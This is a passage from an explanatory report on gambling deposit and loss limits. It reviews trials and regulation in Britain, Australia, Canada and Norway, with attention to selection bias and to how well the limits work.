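A few very large limits dominate the means. Using a method that reduces their influence, BIT estimated that the low menu and the empty box each lowered the chosen limit by about 45%. The median limit was equivalent to £100 a week with the usual menu and £50 a week with the empty box.

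Deposits did not clearly fall. Among customers who set a limit, BIT estimated that deposits over the next 30 days were 4% lower with the short menu and 18% lower with the empty box than with the usual menu, but neither difference was statistically significant. Among everyone invited, deposits were no lower in either group. This second comparison is a weak test because so few people set limits. Even an 18% drop among 4% of customers would lower the overall average by less than 1%.

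A lower limit saves money only if it is below what the customer would otherwise have deposited. The median customer invited to the trial deposited £100 in 30 days, while a limit of £50 a week allows more than £200 over the same period. The form had its largest effect on people who were choosing large limits, but lowering a limit from £10,000 to £1,000 does not restrict someone who deposits £400 a month.

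High limits are common elsewhere too. In the two surveys by Hing and colleagues, 37% and 54% of bettors with a deposit limit had set it to at least twice their usual deposit, and some had set it ten times higher. According to a later article by the Behavioural Insights Team, about one British gambling account in five has a deposit limit, and more than a third of those limits exceed £50,000.

### Reasons, reminders and defaults

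BIT ran a second field trial with bet365 to see whether people would respect a limit more if they had explained it to themselves. Bet365 invited about 24,000 customers without limits to set one. Some saw the normal form. Others also had to write advice to another player, or give their own reason for setting a limit, and bet365 later sent them reminders with their own words, either at intervals over three weeks or when they reached or changed the limit.

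The Behavioural Insights Team found no difference in deposits over the following 30 days. The extra writing also made customers in the two groups asked to do it significantly less likely to set a limit. Those who did set one chose lower amounts, averaging about £2,400 against £3,000 with the normal form. The writing shouldn't get credit for that whole reduction, because the people who finished the longer form were probably more serious about limiting themselves to begin with.

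Only one study by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) made a limit compulsory, and it was an online simulation in which nobody deposited any money. BIT recruited 2,114 UK adults, with regular gamblers overrepresented, and showed each of them one of four mock forms, which allowed limits of up to £500.

When the deposit limit was optional, participants who entered an amount chose £77 on average. Making the limit compulsory did not reduce the average, which was £80. When the compulsory limit was pre-filled with £50, the average fell to £62, although participants could type over the number. When changing the £50 took an extra step, the average was £57. About six in ten participants supported compulsory limits.

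The starting number influenced the limit people chose, but requiring them to choose one did not lower it. A default works much like an anchor, but people also keep it because accepting it takes no effort. It is uncertain how well this would hold on a live site, because a gambler who plans to deposit £300 that evening has an immediate reason to replace a £50 default, and a survey participant does not. A default could also raise the limits of people who would have chosen £10, and the published averages do not show how often that happened.

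### Customers who run into a cap

The trials so far mostly concern setting a limit. *Virtual harm reduction efforts for Internet gambling* (Broda, LaPlante and colleagues, 2008) looked at what people do after reaching one. The study followed 47,000 people who opened accounts with the sports betting company bwin in February 2005. From late September that year, bwin normally refused deposits of more than €1,000 in 24 hours or €5,000 in 30 days. Winnings raised a customer's limit, and people who could prove exceptional wealth might receive a higher one. Customers could also set themselves a lower monthly limit.

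Over the two years of the study, only 160 customers, or 0.3%, tried to exceed a cap. Of the rest, 95% never deposited more than €500 in a day or €1,050 in a month. Bwin could have halved its caps without most customers noticing. A cap that high guards against ruin in a single week, but someone on an ordinary wage could get into serious debt while depositing well below it.

Reaching the cap did not make customers more careful. Afterwards they placed slightly fewer bets per day, but larger ones. The median stake rose from €7 to €9 on bets placed before a match and from €11 to €17 on bets placed during one. Half of the 160 customers had at least six deposits refused, and only five stopped depositing after the first refusal.

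Broda and colleagues suggest that these customers switched to fewer, more calculated bets. But people are most likely to reach a cap while their betting is growing, so their stakes might have risen anyway, and the study has no comparison group of similar customers without a cap. The records also do not show whether a refusal came from bwin's cap or from one the customer had chosen. Bwin also funded the researchers' institute. The study does establish that a refused deposit is not much of a warning, so any protection these caps gave came from blocking the money.

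### Why limit-setters are a misleading comparison

Many claims that limits work come from simply comparing people who set limits with people who don't. The Paf trial shows that this comparison can be very misleading, because the same tool on the same website produced opposite results depending on who was asked to use it.

Customers who saw the question at registration lost practically the same amount overall as customers who saw no prompt. But among customers who saw no prompt, those who set a limit and kept it lost about 2.8 times as much as those who set none, which on its own might suggest that limits are dangerous. Among customers who saw the question, those who set a limit and kept it lost about a third less than those who declined, which on its own would suggest that limits work well.

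The likely explanation is that different kinds of people set limits in the two groups. Without a prompt, customers have to look for the tool, and those who do are often already worried about their losses. A question in the registration form also attracts cautious people who would never have lost much. Statisticians call this selection, meaning that the people who set a limit already differ from those who don't.

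Dropping the customers who later raised or removed their limits from the analysis makes the problem worse. In every group of the Paf trial, those customers lost about two to three and a half times as much as people who had never set a limit. Leaving them out partly selects for people who did not want to gamble more.

The second half of Heirene and Gainsbury's study had the same difficulty. They compared 153 bettors who had set a limit with 153 who had not, over the 90 days before and after. Among bettors with low or moderate earlier losses, limit-setters' losses fell by roughly $270 to $480 more than non-setters' losses. Among bettors with heavier earlier losses, they found no significant difference, though this group included few non-setters. They concluded that limits may be effective at reducing spending.

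The operators randomly assigned the messages, but membership in these two groups was not random, because more than 99% of the recipients ignored the messages and the few who responded chose to do so. If one bettor in a hundred decided after a bad month to halve their betting, and these were the people who clicked on the message, their spending would fall by half even if the limit had no effect.

Heirene and Gainsbury did adjust for earlier gambling. This helps because people often set limits after an unusually bad spell, when their losses would tend to drift back to normal anyway. But adjusting for past losses cannot account for a new decision to cut down. The researchers also could not see whether people who set limits had moved some of their betting to another site.

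They also cite earlier studies of European operators, including work by Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, in which the heaviest players gambled less after setting voluntary limits. This is encouraging because limits should help heavy players most, but these players had also chosen to limit themselves.

Selection can hide a real benefit of deposit limits as well as create the appearance of a false one. In the study by Hing and colleagues, people who began a deposit limit during the four weeks were more likely to increase their deposits. In the same sample, 40% of problem gamblers had a deposit limit when the trial began, against 18% of gamblers without problems. A limit might have kept some of those people from losing even more, but they would still look worse than everyone else in a simple comparison. These figures also qualify the idea that people who need a limit never see one, because many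 problem gamblers do set limits, though most in that sample had not.

### Britain's new rules

Britain has adopted much of what the trials tested. *Changes to customer-led tools*, which Williams (2025) wrote for the country's Gambling Commission, explains that since 31 October 2025 online operators have had to ask new customers to set a financial limit before their first deposit. Setting a limit is the default, and customers who don't want one must confirm that they don't. Operators must link to the limit-setting tool from their home and deposit pages, remind customers with limits to review their account at least every six months, and prompt active customers without limits at least once a year.

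Customers must type their limit into an empty box, as the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) recommended after the bet365 trial. The Gambling Commission's response to its *Autumn 2023 consultation* acknowledges that gambling research on this point is limited and that the decision draws on evidence about anchoring from other fields. The rules also forbid operators to fill in a suggested amount, even in grey text. This prevents operators from suggesting £1,000, but it also rules out the £50 default that lowered limits in BIT's simulation.

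A customer who asks for a higher limit must wait 24 hours and then confirm the request. The wait is shorter than the seven days at Paf, but the need to confirm may matter more, because a customer who no longer wants the increase can do nothing and keep the old limit. The Gambling Commission treats removing a limit, or replacing it with a looser one over a different period, as an increase, so customers can't use either change to avoid the wait.

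The rules on gross deposit limits also respond to complaints from customers who chose a gross limit and later found the operator had switched it to a net one. The Gambling Commission clarified in May 2026 that a gross limit must now also run over a fixed period, so that customers can tell when it resets.

The Gambling Commission considered making limits compulsory for every new account but decided against it, according to its *Autumn 2023 consultation*. It is separately introducing financial risk assessments for high-spending online gamblers, which do not depend on the customer's choice. Dawson (2026), in *Gambling Commission confirms introduction of financial risk assessments*, reports that these will be introduced in stages.

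If the trials are a guide, the rules will lead more new customers to set limits, and to choose lower ones than they would have from the old menus. It is much less certain that these customers will lose less money. Prompts at Paf and lower menu amounts at bet365 each changed the limits customers set without clearly changing their losses, and nobody has shown in a field trial that combining the two works better.

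More than a million players have set deposit limits during the British industry's annual Safer Gambling Week over the past decade, according to *More than one million UK players set deposit limits during Safer Gambling* (Evans, 2026). That total does not show how many of those limits ever stopped a deposit. Comparing these players with other customers would reintroduce selection bias. A better test would randomly vary the default amount or the waiting time, then track spending for everyone in each group, including those who declined a limit. Ideally, it would use bank records to include money moved to other operators.

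Even a well-chosen limit covers only one account under these rules. The Commission had proposed that operators ask customers with accounts at several of a company's brands whether to apply the limit to all those accounts. It dropped the idea because the extra question might confuse people or discourage them from setting any limit.

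## Limits built into gaming machines

Gaming machines in pubs take banknotes from anyone, unlike online operators, which know which customer is making a deposit. To limit what a person loses on machines, a government therefore first needs a way to identify the player, usually with a card. The results of such limits have depended mostly on whether people can play without the card and on what happens when they reach the limit.

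### From the card to the lock

Victoria's YourPlay system, which the state put on all its gaming machines in December 2015, shows how the steps work together. Venues had to offer the original version, but players could ignore it (Whetton, O'Neil and colleagues, 2019, *Evaluation of YourPlay*).

The player first gets a card, either by registering a name or by picking up an anonymous "casual" card at a venue. Anonymity reassures people who don't want the government watching them gamble, but it also lets someone who has used up one limit take a second card and start again. Registered cards can still be shared, because the machine can't verify that the person using a card is its owner. Focus groups in the early *Nova Scotia player card research project* discussed how players shared their cards.

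The player then chooses a limit on losses, time or both. YourPlay originally let players set limits as high as they liked, and players at Melbourne's casino frequently chose limits too high to have any effect.

The player puts the card into a reader on the machine and enters a PIN. A central system adds up the losses from every machine in the state where the player uses the card. It records nothing when the player takes the card out and inserts cash. A system that covers only one casino has a similar gap, since a player can keep gambling somewhere else.

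Warnings appear at 75% and 90% of the limit, so someone with a $200 limit sees them after losing $150 and $180. At $200, play stops and the player can choose whether to continue. A player who continues sees a running total of losses beyond the limit. According to AIFS, players using a loyalty card stop earning points once they pass the limit, which is at least a small penalty. A hard lock removes the option to continue, though it can still fail if an employee can change the limit or issue another card.

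The count returns to zero when the period ends, so the length of the period matters as much as the amount. A player with a $100 daily limit can lose $3,000 in a 30-day month without going over it.

### A card that hardly anyone used

All of Victoria's roughly 500 venues installed the YourPlay equipment in time for the launch, and the software was stable. But in the 2017–18 financial year, players used YourPlay cards for only 0.01% of the money they staked in hotels and clubs. Evaluations of other voluntary schemes had found shares of 0.8%, 1.2% and 13%. At 170 venues, the cards recorded no play all year.

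Part of the problem was getting a card. Researchers posing as customers tried to sign up for one on 157 visits to hotels and clubs.

| Result of the attempt | Visits |
|---|---|
| Working card with the requested limit | 24 |
| Working card, but without the requested limit | 14 |
| Card that did not work | 31 |
| Loyalty card only | 30 |
| No card | 58 |

Staff made at least one negative comment about YourPlay in 46 of the visits, and in ten they discouraged the researcher from joining. The law required venues to offer YourPlay to anyone who joined a loyalty scheme, but they did so in only 31% of visits.

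A venue earns money when players lose more than they planned, so it has little reason to get good at signing them up for limits. Some employees said they signed up so few people that they struggled to remember how. Whetton and colleagues left open whether venues neglected this deliberately. The evaluators recommended enforcing the existing penalties and suggested that the state could also charge venues where few people used the cards.

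Many players had their own reasons for not using YourPlay. Venue staff said that people without a gambling problem thought the scheme was meant for someone else, while people at risk didn't want to know how much they were spending. Some customers mistook YourPlay for a new game. In a telephone survey, three-quarters of players said they often or always set themselves a spending limit anyway, so they may have seen no need for a machine to remind them.

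At the Melbourne casino, setting a limit could remove other protections. Some of its machines could run in an "unrestricted" mode, without the usual caps on bet size and spin speed. They switched to that mode automatically when a player inserted a YourPlay card with time and money limits that the player had not yet reached. Someone who set a $50,000 limit would have gained little except a pop-up message every ten minutes, and could have lost money faster. The evaluators were concerned that players might not realise the card had changed how the machine worked.

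Between 24% and 29% of people who used YourPlay said that it made keeping to their limits easier. Users' spending per session also fell as they used the card more, except among those with a very large number of sessions. This drop is weak evidence that the card reduced spending, because people who found it annoying could stop using it, and the later sessions would then come mainly from people it suited.

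Smaller Australian trials give a better idea of how people respond to a limit they can ignore. AIFS describes one at a club in Redcliffe, Queensland, where 30 of the 45 people who set a daily limit exceeded it. At two venues in South Australia, fewer than 2% of card users set a spending limit. More than half of those who set one, nine people, exceeded it, and six of the nine did not use the feature again.

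Two other trials had more encouraging results. At a club in Sandgate, Queensland, 18 of 64 card users set a limit, and their spending fell from $64 to $39, while spending by the rest hardly changed. In a separate South Australian trial, the amount staked fell by 32% among people who chose to use the card, and by 56% among high-risk gamblers. But these participants were volunteers, so selection may explain the falls, as in the online studies.

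The card can also encourage spending. In Redcliffe it could be used to pay for play, and people who used it increased their spending by 4.4%, against 1.35% for people who didn't. The difference is small and may reflect who took the card, but running out of cash limits spending to some extent, and cashless play removes that limit. *Economic Exploitation, Ineffective Regulations, and a Misguided Trial* (Macdonald and Morris, 2026) reports that researchers generally agree that only compulsory limits can offset this risk. It criticises the state of New South Wales for running a voluntary trial of cashless machines when the evidence already favoured compulsory limits.

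### Reminders and hard locks

In June 2016, Plainridge Park Casino in Massachusetts became the first gambling venue in the United States to put limit-setting software on its machines. The software, PlayMyWay, let members of the casino's loyalty scheme set a daily, weekly or monthly budget. It sent them messages as they approached, reached and exceeded the budget, but it never stopped them from playing.

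Tom, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Preliminary Study of Patrons' Use of the PlayMyWay Play Management System*, examined the records of 101,024 cardholders who gambled there over the first eight months. About 9% of them, 8,856 people, used PlayMyWay at some point. This is far higher than the figure for YourPlay, although the two are not directly comparable because one is based on people and the other on money. The median first daily budget was $75.

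The typical PlayMyWay user lost $47.50 a day, while the typical non-user lost $62.90. Yet over the whole period, users put an average of about $620 more cash into slot machines than non-users. Tom and colleagues warn against reading either difference as an effect of the software, because people had chosen whether to enrol and the casino's files had serious flaws. The researchers also could not link a person's budget to that person's gambling, so they could not trace what someone did after setting a particular budget.

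Enrolment records show that almost 15% of users left PlayMyWay at least once. Of the 1,392 departures, a third happened within an hour of signing up and nearly half by the end of the first day. Some of these people may only have been trying out the software. But a budget that someone can cancel within the hour gives little protection against a passing urge, even if the messages are well designed.

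Ontario's My PlaySmart system lets players choose between a soft lock and a hard lock. Account records from the 180 days before and after enrolment show that players who chose the hard lock staked less, lost less per visit and spent less time on each visit after enrolling. Players who chose the soft lock also reduced their stakes, but by a smaller amount, and they began to visit more often.

This fits the idea that a reminder is weaker than a lock, but players chose their own group, and those who asked for a hard lock may already have resolved to gamble less. Of the roughly 630 people who chose the hard lock, 61% had no recorded play except on the day they enrolled, and another 14% had only one other visit. That left at most about 160 people with enough play for a useful comparison. Randomly assigning the type of lock among players willing to accept either would separate the lock's effect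 from the players' resolve to gamble less.

### A compulsory card in Nova Scotia

Nova Scotia's card was called My-Play, and some players held several. From April 2012, everyone in the province needed one to play a video lottery terminal, the local name for a gaming machine. Players could use the card to see their past spending, set limits or block themselves from playing, but all of these tools were optional.

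Nova Scotia's government announced in August 2014 that it would remove the My-Play system from its video lottery terminals (VLTs). Andrew Younger, the minister responsible, said that 99.9% of players were not using its features and that people with several cards had defeated its purpose, according to CBC News' *VLT cards that track gambling habits abandoned in Nova Scotia* (2014). In the Government of Nova Scotia's *Government to Remove My-Play System from VLTs* (2014), Younger also said that the system had not reduced play by people with gambling addictions. The system had cost C$19.5 million, and CTV News' *N.S. government to scrap VLT tracking system* put the running cost at about C$4.5 million a year.

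The government also blamed My-Play for a C$47.5 million drop in machine revenue between 2012 and 2014, and said that fewer people gambled once they needed a card. These claims are hard to reconcile. If almost nobody used the features and addicted gamblers kept gambling as before, most of the lost revenue must have come from casual players who didn't want to bother getting a card. But casual players usually supply little of gambling revenue. The Nova Scotia Auditor General's *Responsible Gambling and the Prevention and Treatment of Problem Gambling* (2015) reports that about 14% of Nova Scotians regularly gambled on something other than lottery tickets in 2007 and produced about 62% of gambling revenue.

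Perhaps some heavier players did cut back, or spent their money elsewhere. Or the government may have attributed too much of the decline to My-Play, since it also said that machine revenue was falling across North America.

Machine revenue recovered after the cards were withdrawn, rising by C$19.6 million to C$132.6 million in 2015–16, the second annual increase in a row, according to Global News' *NS gambling revenues jump 2 years after prevention program cancelled* (2016). The Government of Nova Scotia's *Gaming Revenue Unchanged* (2015) attributed the first increase to new terminals and games as well as the return of casual players. The province's gambling corporation could not say whether the second increase came from casual or addicted gamblers, because it did not track who was playing and had lost the best tool for finding out when My-Play ended.

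A health department report found no reduction in gambling problems between 2007 and 2013. This is only weak evidence against My-Play, because the card had been compulsory only since 2012 and outside reviewers had questioned how a draft of the 2013 research measured harm.

The province had a financial interest in the decision because it owned the gambling corporation and received its profits. Younger denied ending My-Play to raise revenue and said that doing so would be "morally wrong". The opposition accused the government of "turning to problem gamblers to balance the budget". An independent panel had assessed five options for replacing the system, but the Nova Scotia Auditor General found that the panel never assessed the government's eventual choice, which was to remove My-Play without a replacement. The auditor accepted that the decision might still have been valid.

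My-Play shows that registration alone can reduce the number of people who gamble, and that a government that depends on gambling revenue may not accept the loss for long.

### Binding limits at Crown Melbourne

Victoria made limits compulsory at its only casino, Crown Melbourne, after a royal commission (a formal public inquiry) examined the company in 2021. According to Focus Gaming News, the commission called YourPlay unsuccessful because few people used it and nothing happened when they reached their limit, and it recommended a binding system.

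Since 14 December 2023, everyone who plays a gaming machine at the Crown casino has had to use a YourPlay card with limits on time and losses. Players decide how much they are willing to lose. A player who reaches a limit cannot use the machines for 24 hours or seven days, depending on the period they chose, according to a government release on Victorian politician Lily D'Ambrosio's website. Crown must also enforce a 15-minute break after three hours of continuous play and a day's break after 12 hours of play within a 24-hour period.

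The lock sometimes failed. In August 2025, the state's gambling regulator, the VGCCC, censured Crown for two kinds of breach. *In the matter of disciplinary action against Crown Melbourne Ltd* (2025) records that 22 people kept playing after reaching a limit between 23 December 2023 and 21 July 2024. Ten others received cards linked to accounts that were not in their legal names, in a period that ran to 4 August.

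Crown reported the 22 cases itself. The regulator attributed the breaches to inadequate staff training and found no systemic fault or deliberate wrongdoing. Crown retrained its staff, disciplined those involved and introduced weekly reports on changes to account limits. The last measure suggests that employees' ability to alter limits was the weak point, although the decision doesn't describe how each player got past the lock.

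The VGCCC described the 22 as a small number compared with everyone who played the machines in that period, but its decision gave no total. A rough calculation supports the description. The casino is licensed to have 2,628 machines. If each had attracted only one customer in seven months, fewer than 1% of customers would have played past a limit, so the true share must be far lower.

It is more useful to compare the number of failures with the number of players who reached a limit, because only they had a lock to get past. The lock failed for about one in 450 of them if 10,000 people reached a limit, but for one in nine if only 200 did. The count also includes only the failures that Crown detected, so it would probably miss a player using a friend's card.

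The ten accounts in the wrong name may be more troubling. A nickname does little harm, but a second account under another name would give its owner a second limit, as in Nova Scotia. The regulator did not say whether any of the ten were second accounts. It considered a fine but chose a formal reprimand, partly because the rules were new and Crown had cooperated. In the VGCCC's *Crown Melbourne censured* (2025), the regulator's chair warned of more serious action if the breaches recurred.

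A much larger gap lies outside the casino. Hotels and clubs in Victoria can have up to 27,372 machines, according to a briefing for the state's parliament, *Gambling Legislation Amendment (Pre-commitment and Carded Play) Bill 2024* (Tonkin, 2025). The casino's compulsory limits therefore cover fewer than one in ten of the machines the state permits. A customer locked out at Crown can walk to a nearby hotel and play with cash. In the formula for a player's maximum loss, *kB* + *U*, the casino has made *B* fairly firm but cannot control *U*.

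Nobody appears to have published an independent evaluation of whether Crown's customers now lose less. In a progress report, Crown Resorts, the casino's owner, says that 1.94% of its carded customers played for more than three and a half hours without a break. This figure helps to show whether the casino enforces breaks, but it doesn't measure losses. Even if losses at Crown fell, researchers would need to know what the same people spent gambling in hotels and online to tell whether they lost less overall.

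### Crown Perth

Western Australia's system loses fewer players to machines outside it, because Crown Perth is the only venue in the state with gaming machines. Since 1 December 2025, everyone who plays these machines has had to use a personal card and set limits on time and losses. Crown Resorts' *Carded Play Measures Coming to Crown Perth* (2025) announced the change as a way for the casino to find and help customers who need support.

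The card allows at most 12 hours of play a day and 28 hours a week, with a break every three hours, according to the Western Australian Government (2025). Players can choose stricter limits. A lower loss limit takes effect immediately, but a higher one takes effect after seven days, as in the Paf trial of online limits.

The state's caps apply only to time, and they are high. Someone who bets $1 every five seconds on a machine that keeps 10% of stakes loses $72 an hour on average, or about $2,000 in 28 hours. For most people, protection against financial harm therefore depends on the loss limit they choose. Perth should provide a cleaner test than Melbourne of what a binding limit does, because a locked-out player has no legal machine elsewhere in the state, though they can still bet online.

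### Plans for hotels and clubs

In November 2024, Victoria's government introduced a bill that would extend compulsory cards and limits from its casino to every gaming machine in the state and slow the machines down. The government also wanted to make money laundering harder, which gave it a reason to identify players unrelated to overspending.

LiSTNR reported a plan to test the system for three months at 40 venues from mid-2025 and to extend it by the end of 2027 to all of the roughly 26,000 machines in use. The government later moved the start of the trial to September amid industry concerns. It also gave Crown two more years, until December 2027, to extend cards to all its table games. According to Focus Gaming News, Crown had warned of significant job losses, and the government cited the difficulty of building technology that did not exist when the royal commission called for it.

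In 2022 Tasmania's gambling regulator went further, recommending a compulsory card with preset loss limits for machines in every hotel, club and casino. The government commissioned the consultancy Deloitte Access Economics to model the effects, and the Department of State Growth's *Social and Economic Impact of Electronic Gaming Machine (EGM) Reform* (2025) presents the results.

Deloitte assumed that the card would make it easier to spend by allowing cashless play, and that some players might treat the preset limit as a target. But it also assumed that the limits would stop the heaviest players and that some occasional players would not bother to register. Its three scenarios varied the strength of these effects and the amount of money that moved to other gambling. In these scenarios, total gambling spending by machine players fell by 23% to 46%. Most of the reduction came from moderate-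 and high-risk gamblers, and the limits cancelled out almost all the extra spending from cashless play.

These results come from a model, and Tasmania has not tested the card. Deloitte took its assumptions from small Australian trials, earlier changes to machines and reforms abroad, including Norway's. If Tasmanians borrowed cards or found other ways around the limits more often than players did in those cases, the real effect would be smaller.

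The government published the study in January 2026, the same day it announced a different set of measures. *New EGM harm minimisation measures implemented in Tasmania* (Abetz, 2026) lists longer closing hours, facial recognition to enforce bans that gamblers request for themselves, and tickets that replace some of the cash in machines. Abetz, the state's treasurer, said Tasmania would continue to "monitor progress interstate" on the card. Meg Webb, an independent member of the state's parliament, accused the government of abandoning the card and pointed out that cashless tickets without compulsory limits could increase losses.

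Other governments are still pursuing built-in limits. A bill in the Australian Capital Territory would require every machine player to have a verified account and a loss limit (Tupikova, *ACT Bill Would Make Pokies Cashless and Ban ATMs at Venues*, 2026). Britain will require time and loss limits on new machines in one legal class, Category B, from June 2027 (Tupikova, *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*, 2026). Existing machines are exempt, so for years players may be able to avoid the limits by choosing an older machine.

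### Cost, privacy and lost revenue

Cost is the best-supported objection. Whetton and colleagues estimate that YourPlay cost $57.1 million over its first five financial years. They divided this between the scheme's aims and put the cost at about $3,900 for each gambler who became better informed and about $1,200 for each one who avoided at least some harm. These figures are high mostly because so few people used the cards. The two largest costs were a monitoring fee and wear on the card readers, and the state would pay much the same for both if every player had a card. Victoria has already installed the equipment, and AIFS notes that the state can make YourPlay compulsory.

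Privacy is harder to resolve because a limit works only if it applies to one identifiable person. The anonymous cards in Victoria and Nova Scotia protected players' privacy but weakened the limit. In a compulsory system, a public body could keep the running total and send the machine only a signal to allow or refuse play. In practice, casinos often learn much more. The Western Australian Government says an advantage of Perth's cards is that they help the casino identify risky behaviour, but similar records could help a casino find its most profitable customers. AIFS advises against combining limits with loyalty cards because rewarding spending gives players a conflicting message.

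Venues also object that they will lose revenue and jobs, and they will if limits work. In Deloitte's central scenario for Tasmania, the machine industry loses $432 million in economic value between 2024 and 2030. Hospitality recovers $37 million of this as people spend on other things, and the rest of the economy gains $625 million, for a net gain of $230 million and about 209 extra jobs. Much of that gain depends on the assumption that people who gamble less will work more productively and need fewer public services. The loss to venues is more certain, which helps explain why they fight these systems so hard.

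A related objection is that players will gamble on something else. Deloitte allowed for this, and spending still fell in all three scenarios, but Deloitte assumed how much money would move. Displacement is also a reason to widen the limits, since a statewide card could reduce the movement of players from the casino to hotels, though it could not stop them from betting on their phones. Norway's nationwide loss limits offer better evidence on how much spending moves.

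Finally, opponents argue that adults should decide for themselves how much to gamble. Abetz said that people "have a right to their own agency". This is a stronger objection to Tasmania's preset limits than to the systems in Melbourne and Perth, where players set their own loss limits. There the state requires only that players set a limit before they start playing and that the machine enforce it.

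## Norway's mandatory loss limits

Since autumn 2016, Norsk Tipping, the state-owned company that runs most legal gambling in Norway, has limited each customer's losses to 20,000 kroner (about 1,700 euros) a month across almost all its games. A customer who reaches the limit cannot keep playing by moving to another venue, unlike a gambler locked out of Melbourne's casino.

The estimated number of Norwegians with gambling problems fell from about 55,000 in 2019 to about 23,000 in 2022. The loss limits may have caused part of that fall, but Norway changed several other things in the same years.

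### From slot machines to a cap on nearly everything

In 2001 more than 100 private companies ran about 19,000 slot machines in Norway's shopping centres, grocery shops and bus stations. As concern about addiction grew, the government decided to give Norsk Tipping a monopoly on gambling machines. The private companies fought the decision up to the supreme court and lost. *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2021) reports that the government banned banknotes in the machines from July 2006 and removed the machines at the end of June 2007.

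From 2009 Norsk Tipping introduced Multix, a network of terminals that work only with a personal card and stop at a maximum loss. There were about a fifth as many of them as there had been slot machines. In 2014 the company added online casino games, hoping to win players back from foreign websites, and required everyone who played them to set a personal loss limit. More caps came later:

| From | Who or what the cap covers | Maximum loss in kroner |
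|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Multix terminals | 650 a day and 2,700 a month (2019 level) |
| Autumn 2016 | Almost all Norsk Tipping games | 20,000 a month |
| 2021 | Horse betting with Norsk Rikstoto | 20,000 a month |
| December 2020 | Norsk Tipping's online casino, bingo and scratch games | 7,500 a month, down from 10,000 |
| September 2021 | The same online games | 5,000 a month |
| June 2023 | Norsk Tipping customers aged 18 and 19 | 2,000 a month |
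| February 2025 | Ages 20 to 21 | 3,000 a month |
| February 2025 | Ages 22 to 24 | 5,000 a month |
| September 2025 | Bingo halls | 900 a day and 4,400 a month |

Norsk Tipping (2021) describes the first cut to its online casino cap, in December 2020, as an emergency measure after revenue from high-risk players had been rising. The company also imposed a 15-minute break after an hour of continuous play. The share of high-risk players then fell, but a core group still lost heavily, so the company cut the cap again to see whether that would restrain them. It described the 5,000-kroner cap as provisional, and the cut may not have lasted. A recent proposal before Stortinget, Norway's parliament, puts the company's monthly cap on bingo at 7,500 kroner.

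### Two limits at once

A Norsk Tipping customer usually has a personal limit as well as the company's ceiling, and play stops at whichever they reach first. For example, a 30-year-old with a personal limit of 6,000 kroner a month in late 2021 could have lost 5,000 at the online casino before the casino cap stopped them, and then the other 1,000 betting on football. Raising the personal limit would have let them lose more on football, up to the overall ceiling, but no more at the casino.

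Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths (2018) describe the 2017 rules in *The effect of loss-limit reminders on gambling behavior*. People who played only lotteries or football pools did not have to set a personal limit, though the ceiling still applied to them. Customers could lower a limit immediately, but an increase took effect on the first day of the next month, so the wait could be anywhere from a single night to a month.

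Most people set their limits far below the ceiling. The average personal limit was 3,600 kroner a month when Norsk Tipping (2025) announced the lower caps for young adults. It has since fallen to 3,300, according to *Ansvarlegheit og kanalisering hos Norsk Tipping og Norsk Rikstoto* (2026), a report by the Norwegian gambling regulator, Lotteritilsynet. That is about a sixth of what an adult over 24 may lose.

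The ceiling itself does little to protect someone on an ordinary income. A person who takes home 35,000 kroner a month and spends 20,000 on rent, food and bills would be 5,000 kroner short every month if they lost the maximum of 20,000. After a year they would have lost 240,000 kroner out of an income of 420,000. The ceiling would stop them from gambling away their savings in a weekend, but it would not keep them out of debt. A 5,000-kroner cap on casino games would leave the same person with 10,000 kroner a month to spare, as long as they didn't also bet on sport.

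For most adults, protection depends on the limit they choose. *Gamblers' use of measures to prevent gambling problems and reduce harm* (Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen, 2022) reports that 23% of gamblers in a 2019 survey said they had at some point set a limit low enough to stop them from gambling more than they could afford. Gamblers with moderate or serious problems were more likely than others to have done so.

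### Where the caps stop people

Account records show which caps limit players' losses in practice. *Concentration of gambling spending by product type* (Rossow, Kesaite and colleagues, 2024) uses a random sample of 39,995 people who gambled with Norsk Tipping in 2019. The most a person could lose on a game in a year is twelve times its monthly cap, which can be compared with the largest loss in the sample.

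| Game | Monthly cap in 2019 | Cap × 12 | Largest loss in the year | Top 1% of losing players' share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multix terminals | 2,700 | 32,400 | 32,400 | 5.8% |
| Belago, terminals in bingo halls | 4,400 | 52,800 | 53,690 | 5.6% |
| KongKasino, online casino | 10,000 | 120,000 | 115,928 | 16.3% |
| Oddsen, sports betting | 20,000 (overall ceiling only) | 240,000 | 240,612 | 30.8% |

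In every game, the player who lost the most came within 4% of the theoretical maximum loss, so these players must have been at or near the cap almost every month.

The cap restrained more than a single outlier on Multix. The average losing player lost 5,441 kroner over the year. If everyone in the top 1% of losing players had lost the full 32,400 kroner the cap allowed, they would have accounted for 6.0% of all Multix losses. They actually accounted for 5.8%. Losses so close to the limit are hard to explain without the cap, and some of these players would very probably have lost more on the terminals if they could.

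The overall ceiling affected far fewer people. Among customers who finished the year behind, 99% lost less than 41,732 kroner, or about 3,500 a month, and the ceiling was about six times that. Annual totals miss some people who reached the ceiling in one month and won the money back in another, but the limit still can't have restrained many customers.

Comparisons with Britain, where no such caps applied, are mixed. The top 5% of players accounted for 52% of losses at Norsk Tipping's online casino, against 82% for virtual casino games in the British data. For online bingo, their share was higher in Norway, at 74% against 61% in Britain. The two studies also ranked players differently, so these gaps are weak evidence for or against caps.

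Norsk Tipping estimated that halving the online casino cap from 10,000 to 5,000 kroner would reduce customers' losses by 250 to 300 million kroner a year. The estimate is uncertain because account data can show that a cap blocked money, but not where the money went. Norsk Tipping warned that the reduction would be smaller if customers moved to its other games, and larger if they moved to unregulated companies. In the second case, the customer losses recorded by Norsk Tipping would fall even though the players might be worse off.

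According to Lotteritilsynet, slightly more than 5,100 people a month still lost over 10,000 kroner with Norsk Tipping in 2025, and the number was stable. They are about 0.2% of its customers but must supply at least 6% of its net revenue. All of them lost more in a month than the person in the earlier example could have lost with a limit of half the ceiling.

### High limits as a warning sign

Norsk Rikstoto, which has the monopoly on horse betting, has required loss limits since 2021. *Loss Limits as a Predictor of Future Gambling Behavior* (Tørdal, Leino and Pallesen, 2025) examines whether customers' limits in 2021 predicted their betting in 2023, and covers all 104,413 customers who bet in both years.

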